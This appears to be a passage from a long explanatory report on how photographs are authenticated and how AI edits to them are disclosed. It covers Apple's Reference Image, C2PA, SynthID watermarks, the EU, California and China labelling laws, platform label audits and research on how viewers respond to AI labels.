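Apple calls the result a *secure digital negative*. Like a film negative, it needs developing before anyone can view it properly. If the owner asks for a reference image, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers designed so that even Apple cannot see the data they process. The servers check both signatures, confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone, and then perform demosaicing, tone mapping and compression. Apple says outside experts can examine the software to confirm that this processing does not alter the negative. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), which described the feature before its release, reports that Apple receives sensor data, a hash and the results of the check, but not the photo.

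The finished JPEG carries Apple's signature instead of the sensor's, so nobody can use the signatures to tell whether two reference images came from the same phone. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the signature combines RSA, with a 3,072-bit modulus (about 925 digits), and ML-DSA-87, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. Using both is meant to keep the picture verifiable if one method fails.

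Apple also differs from Google in proving an earliest and a latest time for a photograph instead of a single time. The phone collects a signed time token from Apple's servers every 15 minutes on average. Nobody could have known the token before Apple issued it, so a negative that contains it must have been made later. After taking the photograph, the phone requests a time-stamp for the negative, which shows that the negative existed by then.

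With Apple's method, an offline phone can't get the second time-stamp until it reconnects. If a photographer loses the connection at nine on Monday morning and gets it back at noon on Wednesday, the time-stamps on a picture taken in between show only that it was taken sometime in those 51 hours. Google's Pixel 10 would give an exact time, but the viewer would have to trust the phone's clock. Google's method is more useful to a photographer who is out of range for that long, though Apple's is more cautious.

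Apple's servers score each image on how well its readings match what Apple's sensors physically produce. Gregory explains that an AI model does the scoring and that Apple keeps its workings private because publishing them would help forgers. If a fake gets through, Apple can revoke that one image or every image from a particular sensor. Keeping the model's workings private is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from estimating how often Apple might reject or revoke a genuine photograph.

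The system covers few pictures so far. It works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and only if the owner chose Reference mode beforehand. Someone who photographs an unexpected event in the normal mode cannot authenticate the picture afterwards. At launch the feature was unavailable in China because of regulatory requirements, and owners in the European Union could develop and view reference images but not capture them. Once a negative has been developed, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and removes it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it. After the negative is removed, viewers depend on Apple's development of it and cannot repeat the process.

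### Apple's criticism of C2PA

Apple presented its system as an improvement on the C2PA standard. It argued that C2PA systems attach their records too late, after the camera's software has processed the picture, and that one compromised program anywhere in the chain of edits can falsify the history and "a viewer has no way to detect such a failure". It also warned that the records can endanger photographers by tying pictures to a public identity.

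The Nikon fault is good evidence for the complaint that signing happens too late, because the camera signed image data that had not come straight from its sensor. Google had conceded the general point a year before Apple's announcement, when Lynch and Hanna wrote that a signed record is only as secure as the app and operating system that produce it. They also wrote that Google was working with C2PA on future levels with protection deeper in the hardware, so C2PA's members do not regard signing in software as the final design. The idea of a manifest also allows a sensor to sign first.

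The complaint about editing chains is true, but the viewer's software will detect any change an outsider makes to a signed picture. It cannot detect when a trusted program signs a false list of its own edits. That risk increases with the number of programs involved. If each had a 1% chance of recording something false, a picture that had passed through five would have about a 5% chance of containing a false entry. Apple avoids the problem by not recording edits. It provides one fixed picture for comparison, which reveals changes but not who made them or with what tool. A newspaper that wants to document its own cropping and colour correction still needs something like C2PA.

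The privacy criticism applies to some products more than to the C2PA standard, which permits anonymous signers. A camera that signs everything with one certificate does allow the linking that Apple describes, but the Pixel 10's single-use keys were designed to prevent it.

Gregory's analysis is the closest thing to a reply from C2PA's side, although he did not defend C2PA against the criticism. He heads the human rights organisation WITNESS, worked on C2PA's guiding principles and its study of possible harms, and was briefed by Apple before the launch. He called Apple's method of capture "the most reliable yet seen for ensuring a photo shows reality", and praised its separation of trust in a picture from the identity of the person who took it. He also noted that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of a screen, an old trick that other secure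 camera apps have long tried to detect.

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised the same trick and also objected that Apple's promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple's system relies on trust in one company, while C2PA spreads trust across many, any of which may make a mistake like Nikon's. Apple's approach leaves fewer places where something can go wrong, but a failure of its signing service would affect every reference image.

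Compatibility is a more practical worry. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned before the launch that existing C2PA checkers might not recognise Apple's images. Apple has since offered tools that let other companies' apps display them on iPhones, iPads and Macs. A picture editor on Windows who receives both kinds of photograph may need two ways to check them.

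### Watermarks for pictures that have lost their records

Signed records are stored alongside the pixels in a file, so a screenshot doesn't copy them. An *invisible watermark* is a pattern in the pixels themselves that is too faint to see but that a detector can find. Google's SynthID is the best-known example.

A simple older method shows how a change too small to see can still be detected. In a picture of a million pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, a program uses a secret random rule to choose half the pixels, then makes them one step brighter and the rest one step darker. A detector that has the rule subtracts the average brightness of the darkened half from that of the brightened half. The difference should be close to 0 in an unmarked picture and close to 2 in a marked one.

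If brightness typically varies by about 50 steps across the picture, chance alone moves this difference by about 2 × 50/√N, where N is the number of pixels. For a million pixels that is 0.1, so a difference of 2 is twenty times the usual chance variation. If someone crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, the chance variation rises to 1, and about one unmarked picture in 44 would reach the same difference by chance. Unlike a signature check, which either passes or fails, a watermark check therefore gives a probability, and the evidence weakens as less of the picture survives.

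SynthID uses trained neural networks to add and find its pattern, instead of a fixed rule like this one. That helps it cope with changes that move the pixels out of position. TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026) reports that the mark is meant to survive resizing, format conversion and screenshots. In September 2026, Apple promised to add SynthID to its phones in an update later that year. The mark would apply to most edited images, "depending on the edits applied".

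A watermark holds far less information than a manifest. It can show that a particular company's AI worked on the picture, but usually not whether the AI replaced a face or a patch of grass. A missing watermark is weak evidence that no AI was involved, since many image generators don't add one and heavy processing can destroy it. Most people also have to rely on the company that made the watermark, or its partners, to run the detector.

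Signed manifests and watermarks work better together. C2PA allows a watermark to carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the full manifest, so a checker can recover the manifest if the picture has lost it. The two can also contradict each other. If someone generates a picture with an AI watermark and then saves it in a program that signs a new manifest without mentioning AI, the new manifest may be valid, but a checker that looks only at the signature would miss the AI origin indicated by the watermark.

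### What each system would record about a false crater

Suppose a phone photographs the Moon through haze and records a soft disc, and its software then draws crisp craters on it. The systems would leave quite different evidence:

| System | What it would record | What a viewer could learn about the craters |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro with generative zoom | A signed statement that AI edited the picture | AI may have drawn them |
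| A C2PA camera whose maker counts Moon processing as ordinary photography | A signed statement that a camera captured the picture | Nothing |
| A Samsung phone with Scene Optimiser | Probably no record, because the owner did not use an AI editing tool | Nothing |
| Apple Reference Image | The sensor's readings, developed without added craters | They are missing from the reference image |
| A watermark such as SynthID | A sign of AI processing, if the maker applies it at this step | AI may have drawn them |

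The difference between the two C2PA cameras comes from the source type. The standard has separate descriptions for a picture from a camera, a picture that combines several frames, and a picture that includes material from a trained model. The phone maker has to decide which one fits a learned "detail enhancement engine". A company that sincerely regards its Moon mode as sharpening would choose a description for camera pictures, and the manifest would pass every check. The signature cannot correct that choice, though legal definitions may narrow it.

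A picture that passes the signature check can be less faithful than one that fails it. The phone draws the craters before it signs the file, so the hash is computed from the version with craters, and that version passes. An astronomer who removed them would bring the picture closer to what the sensor recorded, but the altered file would no longer match its signature.

A more detailed manifest could name the Moon mode or map the areas where a model added detail. This would help somewhat, but viewers would still have to trust the maker's account of its own software. The Pixel's saved original is more useful, but someone who receives only the finished picture has just the statement that AI edited it, and can't tell from that whether the craters are accurate.

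Apple's approach gives the viewer a picture to compare instead of a description to interpret, but it is poorly suited to the Moon because reference mode uses the main camera, not the telephoto. With the 48-megapixel sensor and 24 mm-equivalent lens of earlier Pro models, the full Moon would be only about 50 pixels across, and each pixel would cover about 70 kilometres of the surface. The reference image could show the large dark plains and reveal large errors in the placement of craters, but it could not confirm or rule out most small craters.

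It would also accept a photograph of a Moon on a monitor. If the screen showed the Reddit user's blurred disc, the reference image would show a blurred disc too, and the craters added to the ordinary picture would be obvious. If the screen showed a sharp, AI-generated Moon instead, the sensor would record its craters accurately and Apple could sign the image, unless its fraud checks recognised the monitor.

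## Which changes laws and label rules require to be disclosed

Laws in the European Union, California and China now limit how phone makers can describe their processing, and many companies and news agencies also follow voluntary rules. These rules differ on what counts as ordinary processing and what counts as an alteration that people should know about. None of the three laws clearly covers the false craters that a phone's Moon mode can add to a photo.

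### The European Union's exemption for standard editing

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to *providers* and *deployers*. A provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, must mark the pictures the system generates or manipulates so that software can detect the mark. A deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must visibly label any *deep fakes* it makes. Someone who posts holiday pictures for friends is not a deployer and has no duty to label them.

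Two exceptions to the provider's duty matter for cameras. The duty does not apply where a system performs an "assistive function for standard editing", or where it does not "substantially alter" the material the user supplied or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) interpret both phrases, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

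On this interpretation, standard editing prepares existing content for publication and does not generate new content. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission uses much the same factors to decide whether an alteration is substantial, and expects each case to be assessed separately.

Its examples of exempt changes include noise removal, sharpening, minor colour correction, red-eye removal, blurring faces, colourising black-and-white pictures, and "pixel filling" to change a picture's proportions or make it clearer. Changes that need a mark include replacing a face, altering a body's shape, and adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning.

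Colouring is exempt even though it adds invented detail. A black-and-white photograph does not record whether a coat was red or green, so the software guesses from other pictures. The guess hardly matters in an old family portrait, but it matters a lot if someone later uses the picture to identify the person in the coat. Under the Commission's general test, the picture might then need a mark, but the provider cannot know in advance how each picture will be used.

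YouTube's 2025 experiment on Shorts would probably have qualified for the exemption, because removing blur and noise to improve clarity closely matches the Commission's examples. The artist Mr. Bravo, whose deliberate grain YouTube obscured, might have had a better case against the exemption than most creators, because a change of style can count as substantial.

The exceptions suit editing software better than cameras. They refer to existing content and to material that a user supplies, whereas a phone processes sensor readings before there is a picture to edit. The European Commission also excludes "mere observations and recordings" from the marking duty, as long as AI has not generated or manipulated them. That clearly covers raw sensor readings, but it is unclear at what point a phone's processing counts as manipulation.

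### What the EU's mark tells a viewer

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drew up with industry and civil society. The European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to comply and reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. For pictures that can spread online, the code currently requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. It does not name a metadata format, but IPTC (2026) concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the description.

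The signed metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the picture. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage, but do not require, companies to add the type of operation, such as the removal of an object. Companies may also have their detection tools show which parts of the picture AI changed.

Article 50 requires companies to inform people clearly that AI was involved, at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment someone opens a detection tool to check a picture. Many viewers will therefore never learn that AI was involved, because they have no suspicion that would lead them to check.

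Only deep fakes need a label that people can see without a tool. The definition covers AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles something real, including objects and places as well as people, and would falsely appear authentic, whether or not the deployer meant to deceive anyone. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated advertisement that makes a product look better than it is. A car dealer whose enhancement software removed a dent from a photograph would probably have to label it.

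Smaller changes usually need no label. The Commission's examples include removing noise, making cosmetic adjustments and removing a passer-by from the background, though it is stricter about the backgrounds of news pictures.

The labelling duty falls on whoever used the AI system, so it does not apply to people who only share the picture. If a European police force reposted a stranger's AI-made portrait of a suspect, as the sheriff's office in Utah did, it would not count as a deployer. The Commission encourages websites to preserve the hidden marks, but the AI Act does not require sites that only distribute other people's pictures to do so.

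Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. It did not postpone the duty to label deep fakes. If Google's generated zoom needs a mark, the version sold since 2025 had those four extra months, while a system first sold after 2 August had to comply immediately. Companies don't have to mark pictures made before that date, so a missing mark may only mean the picture is old.

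Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A phone maker unsure whether an exemption applies therefore has some reason to add the mark.

### California's record for every new camera

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025 by AB 853, has separate rules for AI systems and cameras. AB 853 moved the start of the AI rules to 2 August 2026. They apply to companies whose publicly available generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden mark in the pictures, video and audio their systems create, giving the company's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool.

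The Act defines generative AI broadly, as AI that can produce synthetic content resembling its training data, and has no exemption for standard editing. It still may not cover more than the EU's rule, because the compulsory hidden mark is for content that the system *creates*, while the optional visible label is for content that it creates *or alters*. A photograph of a real building with a few invented windows is better described as altered than as created.

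The rule for cameras avoids this difficulty because it applies whether or not AI was involved. Makers of capture devices, including phones, cameras and voice recorders, must by default embed a hidden record in whatever the devices capture. The record gives the maker, the device's name and version, and the date and time. The rule covers devices first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028, and applies only as far as compliance is technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted standards.

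This threshold is very low, since even an ordinary photo gets a record. But the record doesn't have to describe any processing. If a phone added craters to a photo of the Sun, it would still comply as long as the record correctly gave the phone's name and the time.

AB 853 also addresses a gap in the EU's rules. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must tell users when a file carries standard provenance data showing that a camera captured it or that generative AI made or substantially altered it. As far as technically feasible, they also must not knowingly strip this data.

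### China's rules on edited pictures

China's measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to put a hidden label in a file's metadata, and to add a visible one where the content might confuse or mislead the public.

The measures use China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, to define which edits count. Those rules apply to image enhancement and image restoration as well as face replacement, so they cover more ordinary photo processing than the EU's marking duty, which exempts sharpening and noise removal.

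The threshold for a visible label is higher. For pictures of people, the label is required from services that generate or replace faces, or that edit pictures in ways that significantly change someone's identifying features. A broader clause covers other services that generate or significantly alter content. The accompanying national standard requires the label's lettering on a still picture to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 150 pixels on a picture measuring 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months.

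These rules were designed for online services. A website that restores old photographs is clearly an online service, but it is doubtful that a phone counts as one when it enhances a picture offline. Xiaomi's Moon mode may therefore fall outside the labelling measures, even though image enhancement is on the list.

### Voluntary rules

Content Credentials describe where a picture came from using categories that IPTC maintains. Four of them matter most for phones:

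| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Digital capture | A recording of a real scene by a camera |
| Multi-frame computational capture | Several frames that the camera merges automatically, possibly with non-generative AI |
| Composite of captured elements | A picture assembled from parts of different real recordings |
| Edited using generative AI | An existing picture that a generative model has changed |

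These categories separate generative AI from other processing. A maker can apply that distinction more easily than the EU's test of meaning, because it knows what kind of model it built but not what each picture will mean to a viewer. The drawback is that non-generative software can also invent detail.

Google's labels follow a similar division. In October 2024 Google Photos began showing the words "Edited with Google AI" in the details of pictures changed by its generative tools. Google also promised to record when a non-generative tool had combined several photographs, such as Best Take, which replaces a person's expression with one from another frame. The Pixel 10 labels pictures from its generated zoom "Edited with AI tools". That is accurate, but the same words could describe a picture from which the owner had erased a person.

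Meta had more trouble with its wording. In April 2024 it announced "Made with AI" labels (PPC Land, 2026), which it applied to pictures whose metadata indicated the use of AI tools. Photographers, including former White House photographer Pete Souza, soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched. Removing a speck with a generative tool could be enough to trigger it.

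In July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", which people could tap for an explanation. In September it moved the label into a menu on pictures that AI had only edited, but kept it in view on those that AI had generated. The new wording no longer implied that photographers had fabricated their pictures, but viewers learned almost nothing from it unless they tapped it. IPTC's categories already distinguished edited pictures from generated ones, so Meta could have used a separate, more precise label for each wherever a file's metadata was complete.

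The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, prohibits many of the changes that other rules require people to disclose. Its photographers may crop pictures, remove dust spots and make normal adjustments to tone and colour, but only as needed for clear and accurate reproduction. They may not use generative AI to add or remove anything. AP also forbids removing red-eye and digitally blurring backgrounds, though both changes are minor enough for the EU's exemption. AP's customers expect a picture to show what was in front of the camera, so they would consider an altered picture defective even if the alteration were disclosed.

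AP's rule concerns what people do to a picture after taking it. A reporter who uses a phone at long zoom could take a picture containing generated detail without editing anything, and might not realise there was a problem.

### Five operations under the same rules

The table applies these rules to five things phone software does. "Disclosed" means the rule requires some record of the operation, which may be hidden in the file. The entries are interpretations, since no regulator or court has settled these cases. The California column covers only the state's generative AI rule, because the 2028 camera record will be the same for all five.

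| Operation | EU marking duty | California's AI rule | China's measures | IPTC categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging frames | Exempt: the detail comes from recordings | Exempt: no synthetic content | Exempt: no synthetic content | Disclosed: it has its own category |
| Learned noise removal | Exempt: the Commission lists it | Unclear: broad definition, no editing exemption | Unclear: enhancement counts, but a phone may not be an online service | Exempt: still a camera capture |
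| Moon texture | Unclear: could be sharpening or new content | Unclear: the model alters a picture and may not "create" one | Unclear: same doubt about phones | Unclear: depends on whether the maker calls the model generative |
| Generative zoom | Unclear: added clarity is exempt, changed objects may not be | Unclear: same doubt about "create" | Unclear: same doubt about phones | Disclosed: edited using generative AI |
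| Face from another frame | Disclosed: the Commission lists face replacement | Exempt, if every pixel came from a camera | Unclear: the person's identity has not changed | Disclosed: composite of captured elements |

AP's rule would probably allow the first two operations and prohibit the other three.

Moon texture is unclear in every column. Under the EU's test, adding craters to a hazy Moon may not change the picture's meaning, because it still shows the Moon, but adding them to the Sun changes what the picture shows. The same software could therefore be exempt when it recognises its subject correctly but need a mark when it makes a mistake. Because the software cannot detect its own mistakes, a cautious maker would have to mark every picture that the Moon mode had processed.

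Generative zoom has the same problem on a larger scale. If the model adds plausible leaves to a distant tree, it has arguably just filled in pixels for clarity. When it turned lamps into windows in Johnson's picture of Starbucks headquarters, it replaced objects. One button press can do both, and the phone can't distinguish them because it has no accurate picture for comparison. IPTC's category avoids the problem because it depends on the type of model rather than how well the model did.

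Swapping a face is the only operation that the EU's rule clearly covers, even though a camera recorded every part of the picture. This coverage is useful because checking each detail separately would not reveal the deception. But the Commission may have been thinking of replacing one person's face with another's, and a maker could argue that swapping in the same person's smile changes nothing of substance.

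### How low the threshold should be

The main argument for a low threshold is that nobody can tell, when a phone takes a picture, which detail will matter later. Noise removal that improves a portrait might erase a hairline crack from a photograph taken for an insurance claim. If a rule exempts changes that do not alter a picture's "meaning", the maker has to guess what the picture will mean to a stranger. The maker also has a reason to describe generated texture as sharpening. Requiring makers to record every operation would remove that guesswork and make an unrecorded change easier to recognise as a breach.

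However, people learn little from a label that appears on nearly everything. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 photographs contain invented detail that could mislead someone. If a broad rule requires labels on 950 of the 1,000, including all 50, a labelled photograph has a 5.3% chance of being one of the misleading ones, compared with 5% for a photograph chosen at random. A narrower rule might require labels on 100 photographs, including 40 of the 50, which would raise the chance to 40%.

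The narrower rule leaves 900 pictures unlabelled, ten of which are misleading. The broad rule labels every misleading picture, but it can reassure people about only 50 pictures.

Two of the largest companies affected have made this argument in general terms. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) warned that people would struggle to get clear context if online content were "flooded with overlapping AI labels". Meta gave a similar warning when it signed the code four days later, according to PPC Land. Both companies have an interest in opposing stricter rules because they would bear the cost, but the arithmetic behind the argument is still correct.

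Meta's first label also shows that a low threshold can be unfair. If a retouched photograph and a fabricated one carry the same label, viewers may distrust the photographer or stop taking the label seriously.

The objection is much weaker against hidden records than against visible labels, because a long record in a file does not clutter the screen. The threshold for recording a change can therefore be much lower than the threshold for labelling it. The laws in all three places already distinguish hidden marks from visible labels, but the EU's hidden mark does not cover exempt edits, and California's camera record does not cover processing.

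The code has an optional entry for the type of operation. Making this entry compulsory, and extending it to exempt edits, would help more than putting the present label on more pictures. A website could then show a notice for a swapped face but not for noise removal, and an insurer examining a photograph of a cracked wall could look up both kinds of edit.

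## Whether disclosure reaches people and informs them

A record of what a phone did to a picture helps viewers only if it reaches their screens and they notice and understand it. Journalists have uploaded marked files to social media to test whether the record survives. Researchers have tested whether people notice and understand it, mostly with mock posts in online surveys. Most of this work used pictures that AI had made from scratch, so it applies only partly when a phone invents some of the detail in a photograph of a real scene.

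### From the upload to the label

In October 2025, journalists made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and checked that the file carried Content Credentials identifying it as AI-made. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight platforms they uploaded it to removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the video's description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content", which do not mention AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on the steering committee of C2PA, the body that develops the Content Credentials standard.

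A test with one clip can show that a platform fails, but not how often. That same autumn, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators, and TikTok labelled only posts made with its in-app tool.

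A second audit in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 pictures and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains many of the remaining failures by the kinds of record that each platform reads:

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Records it recognised |
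|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records, but not the plain IPTC tag that Meta's generator writes |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC tag and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Apparently only the IPTC tag |

These problems come from mismatched formats rather than limits of the technology. Google and OpenAI both write C2PA records but use different versions of the standard, while Meta puts the same information in ordinary metadata. IPTC recommends that every generator write both C2PA records and ordinary metadata.

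The auditors uploaded new files that still had any marks the generators had added, but pictures in ordinary circulation have often been screenshotted or passed through another app first. AI Forensics, which examined search results instead of making its own posts, found labels on about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery and 23% of those on Instagram, though the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts. On TikTok, creators' disclosures were often buried in a long list of hashtags.

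In May 2026, YouTube announced that it would label videos with significant AI use even when the creator had not declared it, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Both of Indicator's audits came before that change.

Viewers who suspect a picture can also check it for a hidden watermark, but the check is unlikely to work. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. Cropping alone stopped Meta's tool from recognising some of Meta's own images, according to a Reuters analysis that EBU Spotlight describes.

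None of these audits was designed around phone photographs. A picture from a Pixel's generated zoom carries a signed Google record. Pinterest missed Google's records in March, so such a picture could easily reach a viewer without its disclosure, which someone could check in an afternoon.

### What people make of the icon and the panel

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023), an early experiment on provenance records, showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. When the record showed that a deceptive picture was a composite of several others, people rightly trusted the picture less. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some disbelieved honest pictures too. They seem to have confused the state of the record with the truth of the picture, which matters a great deal if honest photographs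 routinely have damaged records. The design of the provenance indicator made no difference.

A much larger study tested Content Credentials on news photographs. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed article previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Some saw no credentials, some saw only the logo, and others saw a panel with either basic source details or a full history. The figures are increases on seven-point scales, compared with no credentials:

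| What readers saw | Clarity about the picture's origin | Credibility of the pictures | Trust in the news source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source details | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

A logo alone does little, and among Americans it did not raise trust in the source, but each increase in detail helped.

However, every picture in the study was a genuine editorial or stock photograph, so readers never had to tell a faithful picture from a misleading one. The researchers could not verify how each picture had been edited, so they used the same placeholder text in every edit history. Readers gave more credit to pictures with this generic history. They might also give more credit to a photograph of the Moon with invented craters if it carried a detailed, properly signed panel.

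*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports a smaller experiment, with 105 people, that varied the amount of detail in labels on AI-generated images. Participants found the more detailed labels more transparent but were no more or less inclined to engage with the posts.

People also forget, or never take in, where a picture came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, sometimes with a credit or label. Afterwards, many thought even the real photograph was AI-generated, and the labels did little to correct such mistakes. People who believed they had seen an AI image rated the news outlet about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photograph was real.

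Researchers know less about how people interpret "edited with AI", the phrase that matters most for phones. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that when Altay and Gilardi labelled news headlines as AI-generated, readers distrusted the headlines partly because they assumed AI had written them entirely. *It Works When It Works* similarly reports that labels on political images made people think humans had been less involved in making them, whether or not the images were actually made with AI.

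*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compares wording most directly. Some participants read that an image was "generated using artificial intelligence" and others that it was "edited or digitally altered". The first phrase lowered the image's credibility by 0.23 standard deviations and the second by 0.24. (A drop of a quarter of a standard deviation moves an average rating to about the 40th percentile of the group that saw no label.) Viewers evidently did not treat "edited" as milder. All the images were fabrications, so the study does not show how much the phrase would unfairly reduce the credibility of a real photograph with sharpened leaves.

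### Whether beliefs become more accurate

Labels make people more doubtful. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person one post with a misleading AI image. On average, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The plain "AI-generated" label in the first experiment lowered it by only 0.14, while a label in the second that gave the AI origin and also warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. Disclosing the AI origin alone hardly changed how willing people were to share the post.

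Every post in the test was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as an improvement. A label that made people doubt everything would have done just as well.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social media posts, six of each kind in the table below. They included true claims and ordinary photographs to separate useful doubt from general doubt. One group saw no labels, and a second saw correct labels on all the AI images. In another group, a third of the posts were labelled wrongly, with some AI images left unlabelled and some photographs labelled as AI.

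| Post | Correct judgments when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | More |
| AI image, true claim | Fewer |
| Ordinary photograph, false claim | Fewer |
| Ordinary photograph, true claim | No clear change |

People seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and, to some extent, a missing label as a sign that it was true. The intended benefit was small, as participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not.

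To measure the overall effect, the team used a standard index of how well people tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses at random scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person who favours neither answer, that is roughly a fall from 59% to 58% correct. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the labels didn't help than that they did harm.

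The participants could not tell good labelling from bad. In the group where every label was correct, 67% believed they had noticed an unlabelled AI image, compared with 72% in the group where some AI images really were unlabelled. Even so, about three quarters of the people who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

Other studies confirm that labels reduce belief in true material. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, who found political posts less credible and were less likely to share them when their AI images were labelled, even if the posts' claims were true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar effect for a written article in a representative British sample. Some of this doubt is reasonable, since an AI-generated image is not evidence for the story beside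 it, but it is a mistake to doubt the story because of the image when other evidence supports it well.

The penalty does not appear everywhere. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which AI-written messages about public policy moved the opinions of 1,601 Americans by almost 10 percentage points. Some people saw a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, and 92% of them believed it, but neither label changed how persuasive the message was. This response is defensible because an argument's merits do not depend on who wrote it. It is harder to defend for a photograph, since its value as evidence depends on how someone made it. Yet *From AI labels to trust* (2026) found that labels on AI-generated videos made them seem less authentic without directly changing trust or the intention to share.

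The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels on science posts made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. This result is an outlier for now, but it is a reason not to assume that a warning will at worst make readers too sceptical.

Researchers typically ask survey respondents whether the event in a picture took place, which is a problem when the picture is an enhanced phone photograph. For Johnson's long-zoom picture of the Seattle stadium, the correct answer is yes, and a label that made people doubt it would have misled them. They should instead doubt the small writing and the missing metal cladding.

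### When unlabelled pictures gain trust

The *implied authenticity effect* is people's tendency to trust unlabelled pictures more when other pictures are labelled. Viewers may assume that the platform would have labelled a picture if AI had been involved, but the audits above show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured how AI labels affect the perceived authenticity of images among 877 German Instagram users. Each user saw twelve posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of those six images carried a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on other images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations.

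That increase is partly justified. It was 0.024 for authentic photographs, where more trust is correct. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

Even a small increase in trust in unlabelled images could matter where labels are scarce, because it applies to every picture without one. In Indicator's March audit, Instagram labelled 15 AI images and missed 90. If the German figures applied there, labelling would reduce misplaced trust by a total of about 1.4 points across the 15 labelled images (0.091 each) and increase it by 1.0 to 1.7 points across the other 90 (0.011 to 0.019 each). Labelling might then do about as much harm as good. On LinkedIn, which labelled two thirds, the benefit would be roughly ten to twenty times the harm. These estimates are rough because half the AI images in the experiment had labels, and people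 may infer less from a missing label on a platform where they seldom see one.

The evidence for the effect is mixed. The experiments with 11,044 people found it, but *It Works When It Works* found a total effect near zero, which it attributes to two opposing reactions. Labelled images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic by comparison, but they also made people more suspicious of everything. Which reaction is stronger may depend on the platform and on what else is in the feed.

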